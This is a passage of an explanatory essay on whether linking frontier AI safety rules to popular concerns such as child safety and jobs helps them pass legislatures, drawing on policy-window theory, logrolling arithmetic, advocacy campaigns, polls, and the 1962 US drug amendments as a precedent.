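# Linking frontier AI safety measures to jobs, fraud, child safety and other existing political concerns

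## What issue linkage is and how to judge whether it worked

Issue linkage means joining two policy matters so that support for one helps the other. Politicians can link matters in argument, in one bill or in a bargain. In AI politics, the term mostly refers to linking rules against catastrophic risk to something legislators already worry about, such as children's safety online, jobs, fraud or competition with China. Most US bills define catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The existing concerns have higher salience, meaning that more voters and politicians care about them at a given time, and advocates of the catastrophic-risk rules hope their rules will gain some of that attention.

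Frontier safety measures could be linked to many other bills. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count over 1,200 AI bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2025, nearly twice the previous year's number. The bills cover deepfakes, biased decision systems and rogue AI, and journalists call them all "AI legislation", which Curl and Rozenshtein think makes the policy questions harder to understand. A bill on chatbots for teenagers and a bill on models that could help someone build a biological weapon have little in common except some of the companies they would regulate, but the shared label makes linking them look natural.

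Rules against catastrophic risk usually apply only to frontier models, which are among the most capable general AI models of their time. Several laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Safety advocates disagree about whether linkage gets such rules passed or lets legislators pass something easier instead. Both outcomes are plausible, given what political scientists know about how bills pass.

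### Policy windows and a risk with few victims

John Kingdon's 1984 account is the standard explanation of why some ideas get attention. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) traces it to the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers move independently and meet more or less by chance. Kingdon kept the idea that these elements develop separately and grouped them into three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as something government should fix, often after an accident or a crisis. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, and those that last tend to be workable and well thought out. The politics stream includes elections, interest groups and the public mood.

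The streams run independently, so specialists may refine a proposal for a decade without a problem to attach it to. A policy window is the limited period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide. Policy entrepreneurs are the people, inside or outside government, who spend their time and money joining the three during that period. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that the period is short, and most windows for major change close unused. Policymakers may have moved on to the next problem before anyone can design a remedy for the last one, so the remedy has to exist beforehand.

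Catastrophic AI risk long fitted this model badly because its problem stream had few of what Kingdon called focusing events, which are events that leave victims. The case for frontier rules rested mainly on harms that had not occurred. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) gave 70%. Those probabilities are high, but forecasts about the next quarter-century do not provide victims who can testify before a committee.

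Federal documents from the years before ChatGPT have the same gap. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, coded the problems, solutions, focusing events and indicators in 63 strategic AI documents from 2016 to 2020. Officials mentioned ethics a great deal, perhaps more than in any earlier technology policy. But the events and statistics they cited were overwhelmingly economic or geopolitical, and their broad statements about ethics often led to no specific proposal. Schiff studied privacy, fairness and trust, so the finding applies to catastrophe only by analogy, though a harm with even fewer victims seems unlikely to have fared better. Schiff's later study of Congress, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, found, according to Signé, that public attention to AI on social media drew congressional attention when people discussed the economic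 side of AI but not when they discussed its ethics.

A disaster would not have been enough by itself, either. Signé cites Thomas Birkland's work on focusing events, which open a policy window more readily when the public is already interested, the cause of the harm is clear and organised groups are ready to act. A window of sorts did open after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and organisations concerned with frontier risk worked hard to use it. Two years later, Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, thought the window was starting to look too small for what they had tried to achieve.

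Linkage lets advocates of frontier AI rules use the problem stream of another issue. Parents whose child came to harm after long conversations with a chatbot can point to a victim, a date and a company. If advocates can persuade legislators that frontier rules are part of the answer, they need not wait for a catastrophe. In the literature on Kingdon's model, Robert Ackrill and Adrian Kay, as summarised by Signé, use the term "exogenous spillover" for a similar process, in which an entrepreneur moves a winning coalition from one policy area into another.

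### Getting a hearing and getting a law

Kingdon's model covered agenda setting, or which matters officials take up, but left open why so many matters reach the agenda and go no further. In 2015, again in Signé's summary, Nicole Herweg and colleagues answered this by splitting the process into two stages. In the first, agenda coupling, entrepreneurs join a problem to a proposal. In the second, decision coupling, politicians have to find the votes for the proposal, so vetoes and party numbers matter. Camilla Bakken Øvald later amended this account, arguing that the first stage often yields only a commitment to do something, and that the people who arrive for the second stage bargain over what to do. They may combine policies that have little to do with the problem that opened the policy window.

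The second stage is long in an American legislature. A member introduces a bill, a committee amends it or declines to advance it, the chambers vote, and the governor or president signs or vetoes it. The wording can change at almost every step before the signature. Of the roughly 1,200 state AI bills from 2025, almost 150 became law by Curl and Rozenshtein's count, or about one in eight.

So a link can succeed at the first stage and fail at the second. A popular concern may win frontier rules a sponsor, a hearing and some headlines, but a different set of politicians may then honour the commitment to "do something about AI" and leave the frontier clauses out. Attention is also no use without a bill. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht says AI's rising salience has no policy vehicle to attach to, meaning a bill likely enough to pass that people want to add other measures to it.

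### The arithmetic of adding issues

Much of the theory of issue linkage comes from the study of bargaining between states. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the publicised linkages of their day looked like leverage, with a country using its advantage in one area to get its way in another. Drawing on the economics of exchange, they also argued that countries can complete more mutually beneficial agreements by trading concessions across issues than by negotiating each issue alone.

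Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treats the list of issues as something negotiators choose. They look for a zone of possible agreement, which is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Adding an issue can create or widen that zone. It can also benefit only one side, or eliminate the zone, for example by raising an objection that no concession can overcome.

Removing an issue from a negotiation also changes the bargain. One way to do this is a carve-out, an exception that keeps a named subject outside a rule. Suppose a federal AI bill would override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. If its sponsors carve out child safety, children's groups lose much of their reason to fight the rest of the bill, and frontier-safety groups may lose an ally.

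Inside a legislature, the trade is called logrolling. The invented figures below show how much three legislators, A, B and C, value some measures. Each votes for anything with a total value to them above zero.

| Measure | A | B | C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit bill alone | +3 | −1 | −1 | fails 1–2 |
| Jobs bill alone | −1 | +3 | −1 | fails 1–2 |
| Audit and jobs in one bill | +2 | +2 | −2 | passes 2–1 |
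| Child-safety bill alone | +3 | +3 | +3 | passes 3–0 |
| Child-safety bill with the audit clause attached | +6 | +2 | +2 | passes 3–0 |

The audit clause becomes law in two of these rows. In the third row, A and B have made an exchange, or logroll. In the last, A has attached an unpopular clause to a popular bill and offered nothing in return, so the clause is a rider. Gilbert distinguishes the two in *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process*. A logroll always leaves a majority better off, though it may hurt the minority badly, whereas a rider leaves a majority worse off. Here B and C would have preferred the child-safety bill without the audit clause, so they will strike the clause if they can vote on it separately.

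In Congress they often get no such vote. An omnibus bill combines many separate measures, and *Hitching a Ride* (Krutz 2001) explains how party leaders build one: they start with measures that have wide support and attach others that might fail alone. Members must accept or reject the whole bill, usually without knowing much about the attachments. Asked what was in the 1998 spending package, Senator Robert Byrd replied, "Only God knows what's in this monstrosity." Nearly all the omnibus bills that Krutz identified became law with their attachments, whereas most ordinary bills fail. In a typical two-year term in the 1990s, Congress received several thousand bills and resolutions and enacted about four hundred. An attached measure's fate therefore depends mainly on whether it gets into the omnibus bill, which leaders largely decide before the floor vote. Krutz's success rate is less reassuring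 for a clause that only one chamber has added, because negotiators can drop it from the final text.

States leave less room for this. CSG Midwest's *In the Midwest, every state constitution has a 'single subject' rule* (2024) reports that 43 of the 50 states have some version of a constitutional rule that confines a bill to one subject. How tightly the rule binds is uncertain, because nobody has managed to define "subject". Gilbert quotes a California justice as saying, in effect, that almost any two measures share a subject if it is described abstractly enough. "Artificial intelligence" may well be abstract enough to cover chatbots for children and frontier models in the same bill, but a frontier AI clause in a highways bill would invite a lawsuit.

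### Four forms of linkage

AI legislation offers examples of linkage in four forms:

- A shared argument, with the bills left separate: a senator cites chatbots' harm to children as proof that AI companies cannot police their own frontier models.
- A joint bill, which puts duties on catastrophic risk and duties on another concern under one structure: the same act requires safeguards for minors from chatbot companies and safety plans from frontier developers.
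- A rider on a larger bill: members of Congress add export controls on AI chips to the annual defence bill.
- A bargain in which each side gives up something: industry's allies accept federal frontier rules, and safety advocates accept preemption of state ones.

These forms overlap, since a bargain usually ends up as a single text and may be attached to another bill as a rider. But they help at different stages. A shared argument mostly helps get an issue onto the agenda, while riders and bargains are ways to get a decision. A joint bill has to do both, and it is the form most vulnerable to legislators who like only half of it. The alternative is a single-subject bill, which in AI policy addresses either the popular concern or catastrophic risk, but not both.

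### The five core safety provisions

The core safety provisions of frontier rules are the legal duties and powers aimed at catastrophic risk. They vary in how much they constrain developers.

Whistleblower protection constrains a developer least. The developer may build and release what it likes, but it may not punish an employee who reports a danger. A duty to publish a safety framework, the developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, is somewhat stronger. The developer writes the plan itself, but outsiders can then compare its conduct with its promises. Incident reporting goes further because the developer must disclose particular failures by a deadline. A third-party audit is stronger still because an independent body checks whether the developer follows its framework. The strongest of the five provisions lets a government order corrections and is the only one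 that lets it block a release. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the best-known state frontier laws, stop short of requiring a third-party audit.

This ranking is rough, because a framework duty backed by large fines may constrain a developer more than an audit whose findings nobody has to act on. It also orders measures by their burden on the developer, not by their effect on the risk.

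The most direct evidence on effect from specialists in law and policy is a RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026). It surveyed 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy over three rounds in January and February 2025, using the Delphi method, in which panel members can revise their views after seeing how the group answered. The experts assessed how far each of 11 categories of legal and policy measures could push developers to behave in ways that make an AI catastrophe less likely.

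The panel found most of the categories to be of uncertain desirability and feasibility, and its doubts about feasibility grew from round to round. It considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising categories. It considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government-imposed restrictions on actors the least promising. The experts also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

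The more constraining one of the five core provisions is, the lower the RAND panel tended to rate measures like it. Whistleblower protection resembles the disclosure incentives that the panel liked, while audits and the power to block a release are among the measures it liked least. The low rating for audits may not reflect doubts about whether they reduce risk, because the ratings combined effectiveness with desirability and feasibility. An expert who thought audits effective but politically hopeless would have rated them lower. Experts who judged measures by effectiveness and technical feasibility have ranked independent pre-release audits and incident reporting near the top. The RAND panel was also small, and it finished its work before California or New York had enacted a frontier AI law.

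The panel's pessimism about feasibility still suggests where linkage should make a difference. Whistleblower protection may well pass on its own. If linking a measure to a popular issue adds real political strength, the effect should be clearest for audits and the power to block a release, where the panel expected little progress.

### Scoring a case

The first step is to compare the bill as introduced with the bill as enacted and give each core provision one of five outcomes. A single verdict on the whole bill would hide differences between provisions, since legislators often keep the reporting duty and delete the audit requirement.

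| Outcome | What happened to the provision |
|---|---|
| Kept | It became law with much the same force. |
| Weakened | It became law but covers fewer developers, allows more time, carries smaller penalties or leaves more to the company's discretion. |
| Removed | The bill became law with other core provisions in it, but without this one. |
| Displaced | A narrow law on the popular concern passed, and the core provisions did not. |
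| Lost with the bill | The bill died or met a veto, and no narrower law took its place. |

A joint bill that passes with every frontier clause removed counts as displacement, as does a joint bill overtaken by a rival child-safety bill, because the effect on catastrophic risk is the same. A bill still before a legislature has no outcome yet. Even enactment is an early point to judge the result, since an agency may neglect a duty the law creates and Congress may preempt that duty.

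The introduced text is an imperfect baseline. Some sponsors ask for more than they expect to get, to leave room for concessions, so calling the final bill "weakened" overstates the loss. Others cut the bill down before they file it, so it can pass intact and still contain nothing stronger than whistleblower protection.

The harder step is to ask what would probably have happened without the link. Gilbert proposes a similar test for courts, in which a judge imagines a separate vote on one component of a bill and asks whether it would win a majority. But he assumes that legislators keep their promises to each other, so the audit clause in the A-and-B trade passes his test. To find out whether the link mattered, one also has to imagine the vote without those promises. The audit clause then fails 2–1, so it became law because of the trade.

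Nobody can rerun a legislative session without the linkage, and Gilbert concedes that even his version takes some guesswork about what legislators want. Sometimes, though, the same legislature considered a single-subject version of the provision in the same year, or a similar state tried it alone. Vote margins also help, as do the reasons given by members or a governor whose support was in doubt. Timing matters too, because linkage can't have caused the loss of a clause that sponsors had already given up before the popular issue was added.

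The link may have made no difference to a provision that was kept, if the provision had the votes anyway. A weakened provision may still be a success for linkage if the alternative was no law at all. Advocates are also most likely to look for a popular partner when their own bill is in trouble, so linked bills could fail more often than single-subject ones even if linking improved every linked bill's chances. A simple tally of wins and losses would miss that. It is much better to compare a linked bill and an unlinked one that contain the same provision and go before the same legislators, but few such pairs exist.

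## Arguments for and against linking frontier safety to popular concerns

There are few matched bills to compare, so both sides of the debate over linkage rely mostly on predictions about how legislators, companies and allied groups will behave. Some campaigners expect that linking frontier rules to popular causes will help the rules become law, while Leicht expects legislators to drop them before the final vote. ControlAI, a campaign group that works to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), tells lawmakers about the risk of extinction directly.

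### Shared remedies and a larger coalition

Legislators who want chatbots to stop harming teenagers and legislators worried about biological weapons need much the same thing, a way to find out how a model behaves before people use it. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, from late 2025, Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer at the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, compares AI models with car seats: a maker has to test a seat before selling it, and nobody may use one that lets the child fly through the window. His group lobbied for a California bill that would originally have required developers to put their products through a safety audit, and Weiss prefers that version to the weaker one that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. He thinks testing products for the harm they do would help many people besides children.

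Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. She would rather governments regulate how companies design their products than regulate particular harms, because this approach also covers risks that nobody has thought of yet. She adds that adults are as open as children to flattery and manipulation by a chatbot, so design rules written with children in mind would protect everyone.

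Frontier safety and popular concerns overlap mostly in the laws and institutions they require. A test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm reveals little about whether the same model can help someone make a pathogen, but the duty to test, the auditor's right of access and the agency that receives the reports could serve both purposes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) list the measures they think public anger over chatbot-related suicides could produce: testing before release, independent audits, liability, and transparency rules with whistleblower protection. Legislators could later extend these to catastrophic risk. They compare this process to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security gradually merged into one agenda, though they present this as a helpful comparison, not a forecast. They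 also concede that the pressure could produce only age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans, unless campaigners deliberately present each harm as a reason for broader rules.

Weiss also claims, more modestly, that concern for children has made safety a normal subject in AI debates that were otherwise about winning a race against China. This helps frontier advocates even if no child-safety bill includes a clause on frontier safety, because a legislator who accepts that AI companies need outside checks has already accepted half of their argument.

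The coalition argument is that linking frontier safety to popular concerns would bring more people behind it. *We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people worried about biased systems and people worried about extinction face the same few companies and should pool their power against them. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, on the same forum, proposes that organisers go to unions, churches and town halls to look for common goals, such as limits on the concentration of power. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a broader base may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals.

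Popular concerns can draw much more support than extinction risk. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post by a technology founder, about 300 people came to the biggest London protest held by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk. Around the same time, a small-town petition in Pennsylvania against a proposed data centre gathered over 1,800 signatures and ended the project. The comparison is a little unfair to PauseAI, since stopping one building is much easier than getting a government to regulate an industry. The petition also shows popular pressure blocking a project, and Leicht's doubts begin with the difference between blocking projects and enacting policy.

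### Leicht's case against relying on linkage

Leicht observes in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that frontier advocates, child-safety groups and unions easily agreed to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws because it threatened the measure each group most wanted. A proposal for a new law does not unite them this way. A union that wants a law on AI and jobs has no good reason to support a version with frontier rules if it can get one without them, and the groups' demands diverge further as bills become more specific.

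Leicht also thinks that narrow fixes relieve the pressure for broad ones. He wrote *AI & Child Safety* after a family had sued over a teenager's suicide that ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged. OpenAI responded with parental controls and a plan to detect users' ages. Leicht suspected that developers would lobby for laws modelled on these commitments, because such laws would make the political problem go away. A compulsory age check would also let a company respond to the next tragedy by saying that the system worked and that the child, the parents or the school got round it.

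In that post, Leicht was still hopeful about child safety. He called it a promising policy window, provided legislators used it to address the broader question of how persuasive AI systems should treat the people who rely on them. He leaned towards having government set safety goals and license private regulators to work out the details. He was much more pessimistic in the later post on preemption. A policy window helps frontier advocates only if someone has the leverage to broaden the bill, and by then he saw no sign that the advocates did.

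Leicht bases this on what happens late in a negotiation, when a bill is close to passing but its sponsor still needs industry's consent or one wavering member's vote. Dropping the frontier clause may be the easiest way to get either. The partner groups would have to risk their own bill to save the clause, and Leicht doubts that they would. Political money adds to the pressure to drop it. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started with $100 million. Leicht thinks such a fund could not defeat a popular child-safety bill but could get a clause removed if few voters had heard of it. The partner groups might then notice that frontier advocates attract powerful enemies, and stop inviting them to meetings.

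Leicht supports alliances with other groups. In *Against Wake-Up Calls* (March 2025), he argued that a shock in one area tends to bring remedies only in that area, and that the first big shock fixes the positions everyone holds afterwards. He concluded that frontier groups should build wider coalitions, including with unions and AI ethicists, so that they would have allies whichever shock came first. Six months later, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, he warned that a mass movement would drift towards whichever nearby cause was most popular. He preferred narrow organisations such as Encode, a youth group that had made progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse material. He consistently objects to relying on another issue's salience to advance frontier safety, and would rather bargain with industry's allies, offering them preemption of some state laws in return for narrow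 but strong federal frontier rules.

Part of Leicht's forecast has held up. *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, ChinaTalk's August 2026 interview with him, described AI's political salience as feeling very different from six months earlier. Determining whether the extra attention helped or hurt frontier clauses requires checking the legislative record.

### Doubts among the possible partners

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2024, told Transformer that he was glad policymakers took child safety seriously but feared a patchwork of laws "targeting different risks in different ways". Ideally, he said, federal law would require transparency about frontier companies' safety and security practices and audits of how well they work, and would address risks to children within that framework. His worry is therefore an argument against separate child-safety laws more than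 against linkage. Child protection would be one part of a law built around the frontier rules, so a legislator could not remove those rules and keep the child protections.

Others want the two subjects kept apart. Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, recommends a simple law requiring age detection, content limits for minors and parental controls. This is close to the narrow fix that Leicht thinks would waste the political opportunity. Ball complains that some political actors use child safety as an entry point for a wider fight against AI. He also knows of no online child-safety advocate who has said anything about coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on their own. These agents matter a great deal to frontier policy because they can find and exploit security flaws. If Ball is right, child-safety advocates and people working on frontier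 policy share some remedies but focus on quite different parts of the technology.

In *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, argues that campaigners on present-day harms should resist the broad "AI safety" banner. Chen fears that it would lead to a technical bureaucracy of audits and evaluations that leaves companies' constant collection of data unchallenged. Campaigners who share this view would object to the shared remedy itself, so better drafting of the audit clause would not win their support.

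### Telling lawmakers about extinction

ControlAI campaigns directly on extinction risk instead of looking for partners. It opens its UK campaign statement by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads want the risk of extinction from AI treated as a global priority. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that the staffers and MPs who first saw the statement said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. More than 100 parliamentarians signed. The first ten or so were the hardest to persuade, and after 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began recruiting colleagues.

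She also argues that advocates lose trust when they change the message to please each audience, because they will eventually meet someone who has heard the other version. She therefore advises making no argument that others can't repeat. Someone who presents a frontier audit purely as child protection runs that risk, and Leicht has likewise warned that obvious opportunism can hurt frontier policy. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends a middle course of starting with values the listener already holds, then speaking plainly about the danger.

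ControlAI's campaign had 125 signatories by May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment by lgonza and a co-author. About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign. Both writers belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they disclose. They compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and found that it had recruited parliamentarians unusually fast for a team of about three. But it had not led to any enacted policy, whereas Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, also in the comparison, gathered 412 signatures on a parliamentary motion and got a binding climate law within three and a half years.

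The 48.5% success rate covers only people who agreed to a meeting, so it probably overstates how well the rest of Parliament would respond. Signing the statement also commits an MP to less than its first line suggests. Signatories praise specialised AI for its benefits to growth and public services and call on the government to deliver binding regulation it had already promised, but they don't have to support a ban on anything.

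The proposals that followed were bolder. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. This is at least as strong as any of the five core safety provisions. Sobel attached it as a rider to a government bill on cybersecurity, and the Commons had not considered it when lgonza's assessment appeared in May. He then introduced a separate bill, drafted by ControlAI, against superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that bills that individual members bring without government backing very rarely become law. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, but *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government did not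 consider a ban the right approach.

Similar efforts have reached American politics. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in both countries. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders urging candidates to start talking about the subject now. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), ControlAI's Andrea Miotti says he wants governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

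Plain speaking still depends partly on linkage. The ControlAI statement describes superintelligence as a threat to national security, which legislators already care about. García Martínez also gives some credit to visible harms, especially sexualised deepfakes, which led some parliamentarians to doubt existing law and ask for more information. The campaign is open about its purpose, but it still benefits from attention that other issues have created, and it will pursue that purpose through another bill.

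### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, one legislator decides whether a child-safety bill with a frontier audit clause passes. She values the popular child-safety provisions at 6 and the audit clause at 1, but industry opposition to the clause lowers the bill's value to her by 3.

| What she can pass | Value to her | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The audit clause alone | 1 − 3 = −2 | She rejects it |
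| The bundle | 6 + 1 − 3 = 4 | She prefers it to no law |
| The bill without the clause | 6 | She prefers it to the bundle |

The linked clause survives only if deleting it carries a penalty of at least 2, because deletion otherwise takes her from 4 to 6. Comparing only the first two rows leaves out this option and makes linkage seem to work, since the clause fails alone but passes as part of a package.

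The required cost is the opposition minus the clause's own value, or 3 − 1 = 2, so it doesn't depend on the bill's popularity. If a scandal raised the value of the popular part from 6 to 60, she would want the bundle more, but she would still gain 2 by cutting the clause.

The popularity of the rest of the bill starts to matter when someone can threaten to defeat the whole bill. Suppose some members say they will vote against it if the frontier clause is removed, and that keeping the clause makes the bill worth 2 less to the legislator deciding whether to remove it. If the popular part is worth 6 to her, a one-in-three chance of losing the bill is enough to make her keep the clause. If it is worth 60, a one-in-thirty chance is enough. Pairing the clause with a popular measure therefore increases any leverage frontier advocates already have, but doesn't create it. The threat must also be believable,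 and members who value child safety highly will struggle to convince anyone that they would vote the bill down.

Weiss's shared audit makes the safety clause harder to delete, because deleting it would also weaken the protection of children, though the legislator could respond by limiting the audit to harms to children. ControlAI tries to raise support for the clause from 1, and above 3 the clause would pass alone. Leicht's bargain lowers industry's opposition from 3 by giving companies something they want. A sponsor can lower that opposition more easily by softening the clause until companies stop fighting it, so a clause may well be weakened even if nobody manages to remove it.

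### What experiments and polls show

Groups working on AI's present harms would have a strong reason to stay out of joint campaigns if talk of extinction distracted people from those harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments that tested this in 2024 with 10,800 participants, of whom most were American and 1,500 were British. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, with short introductions. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated possible effects of AI.

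The existential headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was the largest.

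*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, concludes that one AI worry does not usually distract from another. That seems fair for newspaper readers, and it removes one objection to working together. But linkage depends on concern spreading in the other direction, from chatbots and jobs to catastrophe, which the distraction test does not address. Legislative committees can also hold only so many hearings, so two worries that survey respondents hold at once can still compete for time.

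Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages might move people to act. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Jobs ranked first and children second, and the messages about children varied least in their scores. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Most frontier bills deal with mass-casualty events of that kind, so the low score for existential risk does not necessarily mean that people find the bills' subject uncompelling.

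The method makes people choose between messages, so it ranks them without showing whether the lowest-ranked one has any effect. Several of the researchers also work for organisations that campaign or communicate on AI. Still, a British trial had broadly similar results. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a preregistered trial of 3,467 adults, in which Social Change Lab measured willingness to act after people had read about different harms. In the trial, held in March 2026, environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index, jobs 58, relationship harms 38 and extinction 14. Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

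The two studies agree about extinction but not about jobs, which ranked first in the American study and well behind environmental harms in the British one. The studies also differed in their themes and measures. In focus groups by Trippenbach and colleagues, people cared deeply about their jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the risk with political action, which may explain the different results on jobs.

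The plain message may persuade more people when they spend longer with it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the topic beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. These people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and nobody knows how long the change lasted. But a legislator who accepts a briefing is more like them than like a survey respondent who reads one sentence, which may be why ControlAI does well with a message that polls badly.

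Polls show very large majorities in favour of protecting children from AI. Transformer cites 90% of Americans wanting Congress to put protecting children from AI harms ahead of growth in the technology sector, and 78% of Britons wanting safety checks on AI products before children can use them. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which 69% of parents worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. Respondents to the same survey ranked AI itself well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Sources disagree about the level of concern over loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues report that it has held steady at about 60%, while the forum post reports a fall from 67% to 36% in two years, though both cite the June 2025 survey.

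None of these figures shows whether a frontier safety clause would get through a legislature. The polls measured support for broad subjects, and a legislator could satisfy the 78% with a check that covers only children's products. Respondents also weren't asked whether they would accept a delay to a child-safety law to get a frontier audit, which is the choice a sponsor may face. Even policies with large majorities behind them often fail to become law. The forum post notes that 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers, while the government's AI bill has stalled. It also cites a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions, which found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy. The post's author thinks votes outweigh money once an issue gets enough public attention. That may be true of the popular issue, but Leicht's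 objection is about the attached clause, which gets little attention.

### Where the predictions differ

The positions lead to different expectations about what legislatures will do.

| Event | Supporters of linkage expect | Leicht expects | ControlAI's approach implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joint bill nears its final vote | Partner groups defend the frontier clause because they need the same audits and reports | Sponsors trade the clause away and the partners accept it | The clause survives if enough members value it for its own sake |
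| A narrow child-safety law passes | Legislators later extend its testing or reporting rules to catastrophic risk | Pressure fades and the wider rules do not follow | The law matters less than whether lawmakers understand the larger risk |
| Frontier rules come up in a separate bill | They do worse than the same rules in a joint bill | They do better if industry gets something in return | They pass once open support in the legislature is large enough |

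Audit requirements are a good test of these predictions. If they pass in joint bills but fail in comparable separate ones, Leicht is too pessimistic. If legislators keep the chatbot rules and delete the audits, supporters of linkage are wrong to assume that a popular subject brings a coalition strong enough to pass audits.

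## Two earlier laws: American drug regulation in 1962 and the UK Online Safety Act

Most AI laws are too new to show how linked provisions fare once in force, but two older laws have longer records. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which grew out of a Senate inquiry into drug prices, gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to demand proof that medicines work. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 grew out of proposals to protect adults and children from harmful material online. In both cases, legislators enacted some parts of a broad proposal and dropped others.

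### From drug prices to drug testing

American spending on medicines rose in the 1950s as doctors began prescribing new antibiotics, diabetes pills and corticosteroids. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes drug prices as a growing source of economic stress. In 1958 the Federal Trade Commission accused five companies of keeping the price of the common antibiotic tetracycline artificially high (Dominique Tobbell, *Allied Against Reform*).

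Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee. After investigating steel prices, he opened hearings on drugs in December 1959. He suspected that a few large manufacturers dominated the market and wanted to lower prices by changing the patent laws.

The hearings soon went beyond prices. A former drug company executive complained about misleading advertisements and added that some of the products did not work. In the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, agency historian John Swann says the remark surprised people. A 1938 law required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it was effective. If the FDA did nothing for 60 days, the application took effect automatically.

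Officials from the FDA's parent department also testified, and mentioned changes their staff were considering, including proof of effectiveness and government certification of every batch of antibiotics. Kefauver put both into his bill. Theodore Ellenbogen, the lawyer who drafted the department's version, insisted in a National Library of Medicine interview (*Theodore Ellenbogen*, 1974) that the department had planned such reforms well before Kefauver took an interest. His interviewer, the historian Richard McFadyen, suspected that publicity from the hearings had prompted the department to act. Even on Ellenbogen's account, the price inquiry gave a technical reform a public hearing and a Senate sponsor, which is the first thing supporters of linkage hope a popular issue will do for frontier AI rules.

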